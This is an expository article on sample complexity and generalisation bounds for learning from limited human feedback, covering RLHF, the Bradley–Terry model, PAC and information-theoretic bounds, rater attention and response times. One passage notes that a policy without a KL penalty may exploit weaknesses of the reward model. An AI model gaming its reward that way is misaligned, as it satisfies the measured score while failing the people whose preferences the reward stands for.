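# Sample complexity and generalisation bounds for learning from limited human feedback

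## What it means to generalise from human feedback

In learning from human feedback, people judge an AI system's outputs and an algorithm adjusts the system to fit those judgements. Developers use it when people can recognise a good output but nobody can write down what makes it good. Collecting judgements takes time and money, raters get tired and disagree, and a system in daily use has to handle far more situations than people have labelled.

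Statistical learning theory uses two concepts to describe how much a system can learn from limited human feedback. Sample complexity is the number of labels a learner needs to reach a given error with a given probability. A generalisation bound is a proved limit on how much worse a system can do on new cases than on its training cases.

### From what people want to what the system does

Suppose a developer trains an assistant on pairwise preferences. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical piece of data. A student asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. One answer drafts a polite apology with a new deadline. The other advises the student to say they were busy, since professors have to deal with it. A rater reads both and picks the apology.

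*The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) models how that click comes about as a chain, U → H → Y. The target U, which nobody observes, is what the people giving feedback want from the assistant. The judgement H is the opinion this rater forms, perhaps in a hurry, and the feedback Y is the signal the rater gives. Everyone can see the context S, which here is the student's prompt.

A single comparison leaves U largely undetermined. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give an example in which a person asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". The preferred answer names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and suggests checking recent sources. The rater may have rewarded the correct name, but the preferred answer is also longer and more cautious, so a learner that concluded "longer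 is better" would fit this label perfectly. Only further comparisons, in which the longer answer is not the correct one, can distinguish these rules.

The standard procedure for turning such labels into behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts with a language model trained to predict the next piece of text in a large corpus. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains this model to imitate good answers, usually written by people. Raters then compare pairs of the model's answers, which Liu and colleagues note is often much easier than writing an ideal one. The developer then fits a reward model to these comparisons, a function r(s, a) that scores answer a to prompt s. The reward model is often a language model with its output layer replaced by one that returns a single number.

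To fit scores to choices, the developer needs an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(rater prefers a to b, given s) = σ(r(s, a) − r(s, b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two answers have equal reward, the rater picks either with probability 0.5. A difference of 1 raises the probability of picking the better answer to about 0.73, and a difference of 2 raises it to about 0.88. Zeng and colleagues derive this logistic formula by assuming that the rater perceives each answer's reward plus a random error and chooses the answer with the larger sum. The formula follows exactly when the errors are independent and have a standard Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve). Fitting the model means choosing the r that makes the observed choices most probable. Since the formula uses only differences in reward, adding the same constant to every answer's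 score for a given prompt does not change these probabilities, so no number of comparisons can reveal that constant.

In the last stage the developer trains the policy π, the rule by which the assistant chooses its answers, to maximise

average of r(s, a) − β · KL(π‖π_ref).

Here π_ref is the fine-tuned model from before this stage, KL measures how far the new policy has moved from it, and β controls how strongly that movement is penalised. Liu and colleagues warn that without the penalty, the policy may drift away and exploit weaknesses of the reward model. The exact solution to the objective multiplies each answer's probability under π_ref by e^(r/β) and rescales the results. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, uses that solution to fit the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption.

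### Loss, risk and the form of a guarantee

Any reward model yields a rule for predicting raters: expect them to choose the higher-scoring answer. A loss puts a number on one prediction. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. (Training itself uses a smoother loss, minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice, because an algorithm can reduce it in small steps.)

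The risk R(f) of a rule f is its expected loss on a new comparison from the same source as the training data. The empirical risk R̂(f) is its average loss on the n training comparisons. The generalisation gap is the risk minus the empirical risk. Suppose a rule mispredicts 40 of 1,000 training labels and would mispredict 7% of all future ones. Its empirical risk is 4%, its risk is 7%, and its generalisation gap is 3 percentage points. The developer can compute only the empirical risk. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) therefore treats empirical risk as a proxy and risk as the real objective.

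Because n labels might happen to be unrepresentative, a guarantee usually takes the form "with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most ε", where the probability is over the draw of the training labels. With δ = 0.05, the error would exceed ε for at most one training set in twenty. Leslie Valiant introduced this style of analysis, called "probably approximately correct" (PAC), in 1984. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines sample complexity as the minimum number of samples needed for such a guarantee. What counts as the error depends on the goal, and the choice matters a good deal for human feedback.

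### A bound for a finite set of rules

The simplest generalisation bound concerns a learner that picks one rule from a list of M candidates. Take a single rule first, one that the developer fixed before seeing any labels. Its empirical risk is an average of n independent zeros and ones, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average strays from its expectation:

P(|R̂(f) − R(f)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

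Training breaks the condition that the rule was fixed before the labels were seen, because the learner picks a rule for doing well on those same labels. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares this to choosing an archer for a competition by letting every candidate shoot once. A poor archer is unlikely to hit the bull's eye, but among enough poor archers someone will, and be chosen.

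The way round this is to demand that no rule on the list be far off. The probability that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their probabilities, a fact known as the union bound. With M rules, then, the probability that any of them strays by ε or more is at most 2M·e^(−2nε²). Requiring this to be no larger than δ and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2M/δ) / (2ε²).

With M = 1,000,000, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, 2M/δ is 40 million. Its natural logarithm is about 17.5, and dividing by 0.005 gives 3,501 labels. Doubling the list to two million rules adds ln 2 / 0.005, or about 140 labels. One fixed rule would need 738, so choosing among a million rules takes less than five times as many labels as checking one. Accuracy has a larger effect than the number of rules, since halving ε to 0.025 quadruples the requirement to about 14,000 labels.

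With 3,501 labels, the true risk of whichever rule the learner picks lies within 5 percentage points of its measured risk in at least 95% of draws. Ensuring that this rule's true risk is within 5 points of that of the best rule on the list takes more labels, because the measured risk may be too low for the chosen rule and too high for the best one. Each error must then stay below ε/2, which raises the count to (2/ε²)·ln(2M/δ), the figure in the lecture notes *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009). For the million rules, that is again about 14,000 labels.

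If some rule on the list predicts every label correctly, far fewer labels are enough. A rule with risk above ε predicts all n labels correctly with probability at most e^(−εn), so about 340 labels eliminate all such rules. Human comparisons rarely meet this condition. Under Bradley–Terry, even a learner that knew the true rewards would mispredict 27% of choices between answers whose rewards differ by one unit.

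All these formulas depend on the logarithm of the list's length because the logarithm measures how much the learner has to find out. This dependence has little to do with Hoeffding. Picking out one rule among a million takes about 20 yes-or-no answers, since 2²⁰ is just over a million, and doubling the list adds one more question. If a rule consists of two separate choices, say one about tone and one about length, the numbers of options multiply, but the total number of questions is only the sum of those needed for each choice. The logarithm also sets a minimum number of comparisons. Twenty two-valued labels can form only about a million patterns, so even perfect, ideally chosen comparisons could not single out one rule in a million with fewer than 20, and a hesitant rater's label gives less information than a full yes-or-no answer.

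Counting rules gives bounds too loose to be useful for models of realistic size. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for LLaMA 7B, a language model that is small by current standards. A reward model that trains only one 16-bit weight per feature can represent 2^65,536 rules, so the formula requires about nine million labels even if the other layers are left untrained. The figure is this large because the count treats every setting of the weights as equally likely to be needed. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, makes the general point that such bounds may be valid yet numerically loose for models that fit their training data exactly. A better measure penalises simple rules less. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) states that risk is at most empirical risk plus a term for how far the model compresses, and PAC-Bayes bounds make this idea precise by letting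 the developer weight the rules in advance.

### Measuring information

Counting the questions works when every answer is equally likely and always correct. Four tools from information theory extend the count to uncertain and noisy answers.

Entropy measures uncertainty about a quantity's value. For outcomes with probabilities p, it is −Σ p·log₂ p, in bits. A label with two equally likely values has an entropy of 1 bit. If one of the values has a probability of 90%, the entropy drops to 0.47 bits because the label is easier to predict.

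Mutual information, I(U; Y), is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces the entropy of another. Suppose the target U is either "brief answers" or "detailed answers", with equal probability, and a rater's label Y matches it 90% of the time. The label has 1 bit of entropy. Knowing the target reduces this to 0.47 bits, which is noise, so the label carries 0.53 bits of information about the target.

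KL divergence measures how far a probability distribution Q is from another, P. It is KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q·ln(Q/P), measured in nats when the logarithm is natural (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). If Q is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and P is a fair coin, the divergence is 0.9·ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. Swapping the coins gives 0.51, so the order matters. The logarithm of the number of rules is itself a KL divergence. If P spreads its weight evenly over a million rules and Q puts all its weight on one of them, KL(Q‖P) is ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8 nats. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) gets from the finite-class bound to PAC-Bayes by replacing this logarithm with a KL term.

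The data-processing inequality states that if the label Y depends on the target U only through the rater's judgement H, then I(U; Y) ≤ I(U; H), so processing a signal further cannot add information about its origin. Suppose the rater's judgement matches the target 90% of the time and the rater clicks the intended button 90% of the time. The label then matches the target in 82% of cases, and the information about the target falls from 0.53 bits in the judgement to 0.32 in the label. A reward model computed from the labels likewise cannot contain more information about U than the labels do, whatever the training algorithm. *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (Guan, Farokhi and Zhu, 2025) also uses the inequality to derive generalisation bounds. The inequality limits only the information that passes through the rater, and the policy also gets a good deal of evidence about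 what people want directly from pre-training text.

### Labels, target and behaviour

Success in learning from feedback can mean at least three things, and a guarantee for one does not apply to the others.

The finite-class bound covers how accurately the reward model predicts labels for new comparisons from the same raters and the same kinds of prompts. Developers can check this accuracy directly by holding back some labels from training.

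If raters consistently favour confident answers over correct ones, a reward model can predict their choices very accurately and still fail to recover the true utility. Liu and colleagues write r̂ for the reward learned from comparisons and u for the true utility, which nobody observes. Testing the model on held-out labels from the same raters would not reveal the difference between the two.

The resulting policy is measured by how much true reward it loses compared with the best possible policy. Average accuracy is a poor guide to this loss, because optimisation selects for high scores. Suppose the reward model wildly overrates one answer in a thousand. A random pair almost never contains such an answer, so accuracy on labels hardly suffers. But a system that draws a thousand answers and keeps the top-scoring one will draw at least one overrated answer about 63% of the time. *Principled Reinforcement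 Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that, in some cases, the estimated reward converges to the truth, in a distance defined by the compared pairs, while the policy that simply maximises it falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 in expected reward for every n above 1.

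## How much information one human judgement carries

When a rater compares two answers, the learner receives a click, whether the rater spent ten minutes reading carefully or glanced at the formatting. How much the click reveals about people's wishes depends on the quality of the rater's opinion and how much of it the rater can report through the interface.

### Two limits on the person

*The Alignment Bottleneck* turns these into two capacities for the chain U → H → Y. Cognitive capacity is the most information about the target that a judgement can contain in context s, given the person's time, knowledge and attention:

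C_cog(s) = max I(U; H | S = s).

Articulation capacity is the most information about the judgement that the feedback can contain, given the buttons or text boxes on offer:

C_art(s) = max I(H; Y | S = s).

The capacity in that context, C(s), is the smaller of the two, and C is its average over contexts. Conditioning on S excludes what the prompt already reveals about the target from the person's contribution.

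No feedback can carry more than C(s) bits about the target. To prove this, expand the information that the judgement and the feedback jointly hold about U in two ways:

I(U; H) + I(U; Y | H) = I(U; Y) + I(U; H | Y).

The feedback Y depends on the target U only through the judgement H, so I(U; Y | H) is zero. Since mutual information is never negative, expanding I(U; H, Y) by the chain rule in both orders shows that I(U; Y) is at most I(U; H). Expanding I(U, H; Y) the same way shows that I(U; Y) is also at most I(H; Y). Every step also holds within a single context. *The Alignment Bottleneck* uses C in both a lower bound on the error and a PAC-Bayes bound.

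Two buttons have an articulation capacity of at most 1 bit, even when an expert spends an hour on a pair. A comment box raises that limit but doesn't help a rater who cannot follow the code under review. Suppose a rater can form judgements worth 3 bits on half of the prompts and 0.1 bits on the other half, but has only two buttons to report them. The rater can then convey at most 1 bit per prompt on the first half and 0.1 bits on the second, an average of 0.55 bits. Adding a comment box would raise the figure for the first half, but the second half would need a better-informed rater.

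The bound can be loose. For the earlier rater who is 90% reliable at each step, the bound is 0.53 bits, but the click carries only 0.32 bits. The capacities also depend on how varied people's wishes are, since nobody can convey much about a target that hardly varies.

### The information in one comparison

Suppose either answer is equally likely to be the better one, and the rater picks the better one with probability p. As in the earlier example of a 90% match, we subtract the entropy of the rater's errors, h(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p), from the label's 1 bit of entropy. The label therefore carries 1 − h(p) bits of information about which answer is better.

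A human label that is correct 73% of the time, the accuracy the Bradley–Terry model predicts for a reward difference of 1, carries about 0.16 bits. If raters err independently, n labels carry at most n times as much. Identifying one rule among a million takes 19.9 bits, so it requires at least 126 such labels.

| Rater's accuracy | Bits per label | Fewest labels to single out one rule in a million |
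|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.007 | 2,759 |
| 60% | 0.029 | 687 |
| 73% | 0.159 | 126 |
| 80% | 0.278 | 72 |
| 90% | 0.531 | 38 |
| 100% | 1 | 20 |

When a rater's accuracy is near 50%, the information in each judgement grows with the square of the rater's edge over chance, so a rater who is right 60% of the time supplies four times as much as one who is right 55% of the time. All the counts assume ideally chosen questions, and ordinary questions need more labels.

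Researchers cannot observe the correct judgement, so they report how often raters agree rather than how accurate they are. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 labelled each of 5,651 comparisons, and pairs of experts agreed 71.4% of the time. Agreement beyond chance was highest on law and regulation and lowest on the arts. *TaP* (2025), which allowed ties, found that people agreed nearly 80% of the time on 300 samples.

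If two raters independently make the right choice with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². At 73% accuracy, they would agree on only 61% of pairs. Agreement of 71.4% corresponds to an accuracy of about 83%, or 0.34 bits per label. The same agreement would arise if 43% of pairs were obvious to everyone and raters guessed at random on the rest, but the average would then be 0.43 bits per label. So the assumed 73% looks pessimistic for these experts, provided their errors are independent. If they all favour longer reports, they will agree more often while their labels carry less information about the target.

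The rubrics paper treats 71.4% as a practical ceiling for any model trained on its labels, which seems too strict. If the experts are equally accurate, a model that averaged out their individual errors would match a single expert about 83% of the time, more often than a second expert does.

### When attention varies

So far p has been a property of the rater. In practice the same rater notices a rude reply at once and misses a subtle security hole. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, builds this into the choice model. The log-odds of a choice are ln(p/(1 − p)), and under Bradley–Terry they equal the reward difference. Xing replaces this with

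log-odds = η + β·Δ.

Δ is the difference in reward that the rater would perceive after taking everything relevant into account. The attention multiplier β, which is zero or more, depends on the pair. The default η covers habits unrelated to reward, such as favouring the answer on the left.

The form comes from the economic theory of rational inattention. If a person maximises the benefit of choosing well minus κ for each unit of information they use, their log-odds take this form, with β = 1/κ. The derivation is exact only under particular conditions, and Xing presents the equation as an assumption motivated by the theory.

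A near-even split can arise in two ways. Raters can split 55 to 45 on two essays because the rewards differ by only 0.2, with β = 1. They can also split 55 to 45 on two programs whose rewards differ by 4 because one has a security hole, if the hole is hard to see and β is therefore only 0.05. Xing calls the essays hard to compare because their rewards are close, and the programs hard to compare because the difference is hidden. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the votes assigns both pairs the same small reward gap, even though the programs are the pair that matters for safety.

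A β that is the same for every pair is harmless because it scales all rewards by the same factor. A default can be harmful even when the model fits perfectly. If raters favour familiar formatting by a fixed amount, the fitted reward of each answer includes a bonus for formatting.

Differences in raters' attention between pairs can reverse a ranking. In Xing's example, three answers have true rewards A = 2, B = 1 and C = 0, and there are no defaults. Raters easily see that B beats C but struggle to see that A beats either, so the log-odds are ε for A over B, ε for A over C, and 5ε for B over C. The majority prefers the better answer in every pair, but no set of scores can reproduce these votes, because A's lead over C would have to equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C, which is 6ε rather than ε.

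The Bradley–Terry scores are then a compromise between the comparisons. With equally frequent comparisons, small ε and C's score fixed at 0, the scores x for A and y for B solve 2x − y = 2ε and 2y − x = 4ε. The solution is x = 8ε/3 and y = 10ε/3, so B's wide margin over C lifts its score above A's. The order is still wrong at ε = 0.4, where raters choose A over B 60% of the time but the fitted model predicts that they will choose B 53% of the time. This is the result with unlimited data, so more votes would not correct it.

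Looking only at the majorities would give the right order here, but this method fails once defaults can vary from pair to pair. Xing proves that for any rewards, attention multipliers and choice probabilities, there are defaults that make the model fit those probabilities exactly. A larger reward model would face the same ambiguity. Even without defaults, the votes don't determine the sizes of the reward gaps, because a small gap Δ with a high attention multiplier β can give the same product β·Δ as a large gap with a low one.

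Assuming some structure in the default makes part of the problem solvable. In *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026) model a user who accepts or rejects an assistant's edits, and whose default tendency to reject an edit grows with its size. An edit the user will probably reject then reveals the most about how strongly size deters them. In the paper's worked example, the most informative edit has about a 17% chance of acceptance. The evidence comes from simulated users.

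### Attention and the number of labels

Low attention also makes each label less informative. When β is small, Xing's approximation for the information that a label carries about Δ, without a default, is

I(Δ; Y) ≈ β²·Var(Δ)/8 nats,

where Var(Δ) is the variance of the possible reward differences. Halving attention leaves about a quarter of the information. If Δ is either +1 or −1, a label carries 0.16 bits at β = 1 and 0.044 bits at β = 0.5. At β = 0 the label is a fair coin with a full bit of entropy and no information about reward. This is a trap for anyone who picks out pairs with split votes as the most informative, since the split may only show that nobody was paying attention.

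The cost in labels follows from a simple test. Suppose the reward difference is either +δ or −δ, and a learner who knows β has to decide which. The KL divergence between the label's distributions in the two cases is βδ·tanh(βδ/2), at most (βδ)²/2, and n independent labels multiply it by n. A learner who errs with probability at most α needs a total divergence of at least 2(1 − 2α)², so

n ≥ 4(1 − 2α)² / (β²δ²).

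With δ = 1 and α = 0.05, the exact version of the bound gives a minimum of 4 labels at β = 1 and 325 at β = 0.1. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that a majority vote over about 2,400 labels is enough at β = 0.1. If attention can be arbitrarily close to zero, no fixed number of labels is enough.

Xing's Theorem 1 extends the argument to a choice among M equally likely reward functions. Let d_t be an upper limit on the KL divergence, in nats, between the distributions that any two candidates predict for label t. Then any learner picks the wrong function with probability at least

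1 − (d₁ + … + d_n + ln 2) / ln M.

The theorem holds even if the learner chooses each question based on earlier answers. For small reward differences, the divergence d_t is proportional to the square of attention, so the total divergence depends on the sum of squared attention over all labels. For a million candidates and a 5% chance of failure, the divergences must add up to at least 12.4 nats. If the candidates disagree only about the sign of each difference, reaching that total takes 27 labels at βδ = 1 and 2,489 at βδ = 0.1.

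The figure of 27 labels is too low. Counting mutual information directly, with the same tolerance for failure, gives a requirement of nearly 120. The theorem gives a lower figure because it uses the divergence between two candidates, which at this accuracy is about four times the information a label carries. The theorem is mainly useful for showing how the requirement changes with attention.

### Evidence from votes and response times

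Xing looked for evidence of the theory in two existing datasets. The first contains 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. After dropping ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models. If each model had a single underlying score, the log-odds of each model beating the next would add up to zero around any loop of models, apart from sampling noise. The part of the log-odds that did not fit a single score accounted for 4.2% of the total squared log-odds. In 2,000 datasets simulated with a single score per model, this share averaged 2.5% and reached 4.2% in only 0.8% of the datasets.

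A single score comes close to explaining these votes, but not completely. The best one loses 0.0034 bits per comparison, of which Xing attributes only about 0.0013 to a real misfit. The result also weakens when ties count as half a win for each side (p = 0.06). It doesn't show that attention is the cause either, because pooling votes from many people and prompts can produce loops on its own, for example if one model is better at code and another at poetry.

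The second dataset gives more direct evidence because the experimenters knew the right answers. Twenty-five people made 31,854 choices about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The slope of the log-odds against the true gap, which corresponds to β, ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across participants. By the square law, labels from the participant with the steepest slope carried up to 36 times as much information about small gaps as labels from the participant with the shallowest. Xing's β does not separate effort from eyesight, so some of this variation reflects ability.

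A single choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer and 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was, while response time carried 0.035 bits about how much closer it was. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. An extra second spent looking at one bar was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, though people may also look longer at what they are about to choose. Judging angles is very different from judging essays, but annotation platforms could easily record response times.

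### Rankings and graded ratings

A ranking of K outputs can take K! different values, so it carries at most log₂ K! bits, which is 4.6 bits for four outputs and 18.5 for nine. A ranking of four implies six pairwise labels, but these carry less information than six separate comparisons, because a rater who puts A above B and B above C has already ranked A above C. Two separate comparisons of the same four outputs would carry at most 2 bits, so the ranking provides more information for the same reading. This holds only if the rater can tell the middle outputs apart, since otherwise the additional detail is noise.

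Graded labels such as "slightly better" carry information that a plain choice between two answers discards. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) give each grade a number between 0 and 1, and assume that a rater's average grade equals the share of the population that prefers the first answer. If that share is 80%, a rater with two options picks the first answer 80% of the time. A rater who can also declare a tie, scored 0.5, can reach the same average by choosing "better" 60% of the time and "same" 40%. This lowers the variance of the label from 0.16 to 0.06, so estimating the share with the same precision would take between two and three times as many two-option labels.

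The general proof uses the fact that flipping a coin weighted by the graded label reproduces the plain label, so the plain label is a noisier copy of the graded one and cannot contain more information. Liu, Pan and colleagues show that finer grades tighten generalisation bounds by reducing Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a class of models fits random noise. In their experiments, reward models trained on finer grades were more accurate, including on data unlike the training data.

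All of this assumes that raters use the scale without bias, but they often use it very differently. In the image-aesthetics study *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators scored items from 1 to 5. One annotator's average was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of extreme scores ranged from 10% to 81% across annotators. When the annotators compared pairs instead, their rankings were closer to the consensus. If a learner has no information about how a particular person uses the scale, it has to use some of the labels to estimate this. Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest defining the grades for raters, for instance by saying that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the answer.

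### Demonstrations and written critiques

Someone who writes an ideal answer picks it from an enormous number of possible texts, so the format hardly limits how much they can convey. Most of the text's entropy, however, comes from wording and has little to do with the target. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) analyse how well a learner can infer a reward from an expert's behaviour when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. When the expert fits the model and actions have predictable results, as adding a word to a text does, no method improves on that rate by more than a logarithmic factor.

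Comparisons achieve the same rate if the Bradley–Terry model is correct, so the advantage of demonstrations is that each one contributes more. A comparison measures the reward difference between two answers, while a demonstration is a choice among all possible answers and provides information about many features at once. However, a demonstration provides no information about features that did not affect what the expert did, and it requires someone who can write a good answer as well as recognise one.

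A written critique can show where an error is. *Text2Grad* (2025) criticises single-number rewards for obscuring this, and *Critique-GRPO* (2025) argues that critiques can reduce the number of samples exponentially. For example, suppose a solution has ten steps with four options each, and only one of the 1,048,576 possible solutions is correct. A learner that hears only "right" or "wrong" may have to try nearly all of them. If a critic also names the first wrong step, the learner can fix the steps in order and needs at most 31 attempts.

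This argument depends on a critic who can find the wrong step. In the U → H → Y chain, free text increases articulation capacity but not cognitive capacity, so a rater who missed a security hole will not mention it, however fluent the written feedback is.

### Response times

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, work out what a learner gains from knowing how long each choice took. They use a model from psychology in which evidence drifts towards the better option, at a speed equal to the reward difference r, with random noise on top. The person chooses when the evidence reaches a threshold a on either side. This gives

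P(choose the first) = σ(2a·r), average time = a·tanh(a·r)/r.

The choice probabilities are exactly those of Bradley–Terry. With a = 1, a person picks the better option 99.8% of the time at r = 3 and 99.97% at r = 4, so the two cases are hard to tell apart from choices alone. They are easier to tell apart from the average times, which are 0.33 and 0.25. Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for linear rewards, the error of a choice-only method grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error of their own method grows only polynomially.

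The gain comes mostly from lopsided comparisons. In the simplest case of their formulas, with one unknown and one repeated question, a learner that sees only choices needs about 34 times as many labels for the same precision at r = 3, but only 18% more at r = 0.5, where accuracy is 73%.

Response times can also help with Xing's ambiguity between close and hidden pairs. The threshold a plays the same role in the choice formula as attention, and repeated answers to the same question give an average choice and an average response time, which are enough to solve for a and r. When answers split nearly evenly, slow answers suggest a close pair and quick ones suggest that raters did not look. Timing cannot distinguish a close pair from one where raters looked hard but could not see the flaw, because the evidence drifts slowly in both cases. For text, reading time is a further complication. Sawarni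 and colleagues tested their method on synthetic data and image preferences.

### What a bit is worth

Bits measure how far a signal narrows down the possibilities, not how much those possibilities differ in value. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, prove a lemma that illustrates this. Suppose a developer trains N candidate models without feedback on correctness, then uses the correct answers to choose one. The choice is a number from 1 to N, so it conveys at most log₂ N bits about those answers. As the authors point out, one bit can be enough to choose between a perfect candidate and a poor one.

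In one experiment, they took a partly trained version of OLMo-2, an open language model, that solved 13.5% of a set of arithmetic problems, and trained it eight times with rewards decided by coin flips. The runs ended at 40.3% on average, and the best reached 77.5%. Picking the best run conveys at most 3 bits, but gives a model that scores 37 percentage points above the average. These results depended heavily on the starting point, and random rewards made some later versions of the model worse on average.

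Conversely, a hundred clicks may establish beyond doubt that raters prefer British spelling. This is information about the target, but it does not fix the security hole.

Finding the exact rule therefore takes at least 126 labels, but few applications need that precision. If, for any target people might have in mind, one rule in eight would be good enough, the minimum falls from 20 bits to 3, or about 19 labels at 73% accuracy.

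## How many comparisons it takes to learn a reward function

A reward function has real-valued weights, so a learner cannot pick it from a finite list. What matters is how close the fitted weights come to the true ones for a given number of labels. Theorists understand this best for a linear reward,

r(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + … + θ_dφ_d(s, a).

Here φ(s, a) is a list of d numbers, called features, that describe answer a to prompt s, and θ is a list of d weights. In a language model, the features can be the inputs to the output layer, so LLaMA 7B would have d = 4,096. Training adjusts only θ, not the features.

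Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater prefers answer a to answer b with probability σ(θ·x), where x = φ(s, a) − φ(s, b) is the difference in their features. The usual method, maximum-likelihood estimation, uses the n observed choices to compute an estimate θ̂ of the weights θ. The loss it minimises is convex, so a descent algorithm cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not global.

### The estimation theorem

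Suppose that no feature list is longer than L and that the true weights θ* are no longer than B, where length means the square root of the sum of squares. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ C·√((d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ²n)),

where C is a fixed constant. (The full statement has a small extra term for directions in which the compared answers never differ.)

The norm on the left side is the typical error in the estimated reward differences for the n pairs that people compared. Its square is the average of ((θ̂ − θ*)·x)² over those pairs. If both answers in every pair had the same length, a wrong weight on length would not add to this error, so the theorem would guarantee nothing about that weight.

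On the right side, d is the number of unknown weights. Halving the error takes four times as many labels, as in the finite-class bound. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% takes few extra labels, because it adds only 3.9 to d. The remaining factor, γ, is the slope of the logistic curve at the largest reward difference that L and B allow.

The proof compares label noise with the curvature of the loss. At the true weights θ*, the gradient of the loss would be zero if every label equalled its probability. Random labels make the gradient nonzero, but its expected squared size in the dual of the Σ-norm is at most d/(4n), because a binary label has variance p(1 − p), which never exceeds 1/4. This gradient moves the minimum away from θ*, and moves it further when the curvature is low. The curvature for each pair is also p(1 − p), the slope of the logistic curve, and is never below γ. Together,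 these bounds give an expected squared error of at most d/(γ²n).

### The range of rewards

If R is the largest possible reward difference, then

γ = 1/(2 + e^R + e^(−R)).

For large R this is close to e^(−R), so each extra unit of range multiplies 1/γ², and with it the number of labels in the bound, by about 7.4. (In their lemma for pairs, Zhu and colleagues evaluate the slope at LB. Two rewards between −LB and LB can differ by 2LB, though, and their later theorem for rankings, which includes pairs as a special case, uses 2LB. That is the safer value for R.)

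The slope matters because, as in the response-time example, it is hard to estimate the size of a reward difference when nearly everyone picks the same answer. Raising the difference from 4 to 5 increases the better answer's share of votes only from 98.2% to 99.3%.

Take d = 4,096 and aim for a typical error of 0.5 in the reward differences.

| | R = 2 | R = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest share of votes for the better answer | 88% | 99.75% |
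| γ | 0.105 | 0.0025 |
| Labels needed according to d/(γ²n) | 1.5 million | 2.7 billion |
| Labels needed according to d/(γn) | 156,000 | 6.6 million |

The last row uses large-sample theory. Zhu and colleagues show that, as n grows, the errors approach a normal distribution whose spread depends on the information in the labels. One factor of γ then cancels, because the lopsided pairs that flatten the loss also have very predictable labels and so add little noise. The general theorem keeps that factor because it assumes the flattest possible loss and the noisiest possible labels together, which never happens.

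Even the figure of 6.6 million assumes that every compared pair has the maximum reward difference of 6. If all the compared answers were close in reward, about 66,000 labels would be enough. An error of 0.5 is also harmless for some purposes. For example, estimating a difference of 6 as 5.5 changes the predicted share of votes only from 99.75% to 99.59%.

### What no estimator can beat

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, study d items that each have their own score, such as d chess players or d chatbots. This is a linear reward with one feature per item. They calculate the minimax error, which is the smallest worst-case error any estimator can achieve. For a fixed range of scores and n comparisons, the minimax squared error in the data-weighted norm is of order d/n, and maximum likelihood achieves it up to a constant factor.

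The lower bound uses the same kind of argument as Xing's theorem about choosing among M reward functions. It constructs a list of score vectors that are all at least ε apart but predict similar labels. In d dimensions, the logarithm of the list's length can grow in proportion to d. The n labels provide only about nε² nats for telling any two vectors apart. Unless nε² is at least of order d, any learner will often pick the wrong vector, so the squared error cannot fall much below d/n. Zhu and colleagues state that a similar argument covers general features.

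The two bounds match in d and n but not in the range of scores. As the range grows, the upper bound rises and the lower bound falls, so exactly how much a wide range increases the error remains an open question. Some increase is unavoidable, because Shah and colleagues also prove that the minimax error grows without limit if the scores have no cap. An item that wins all its comparisons might have a score of 5 or 500, since both would produce the same labels.

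Shah and colleagues find the same rate in d and n whether people give numerical scores or comparisons, so the choice between them depends on how noisy each kind of answer is.

### Which pairs people compare

The error in the individual scores depends on which pairs people compare, but the data-weighted error does not. If the items fall into groups and people never compare items from different groups, the labels contain no information about how the groups' scores relate. If people compare only a few pairs across groups, the labels contain a little information about this.

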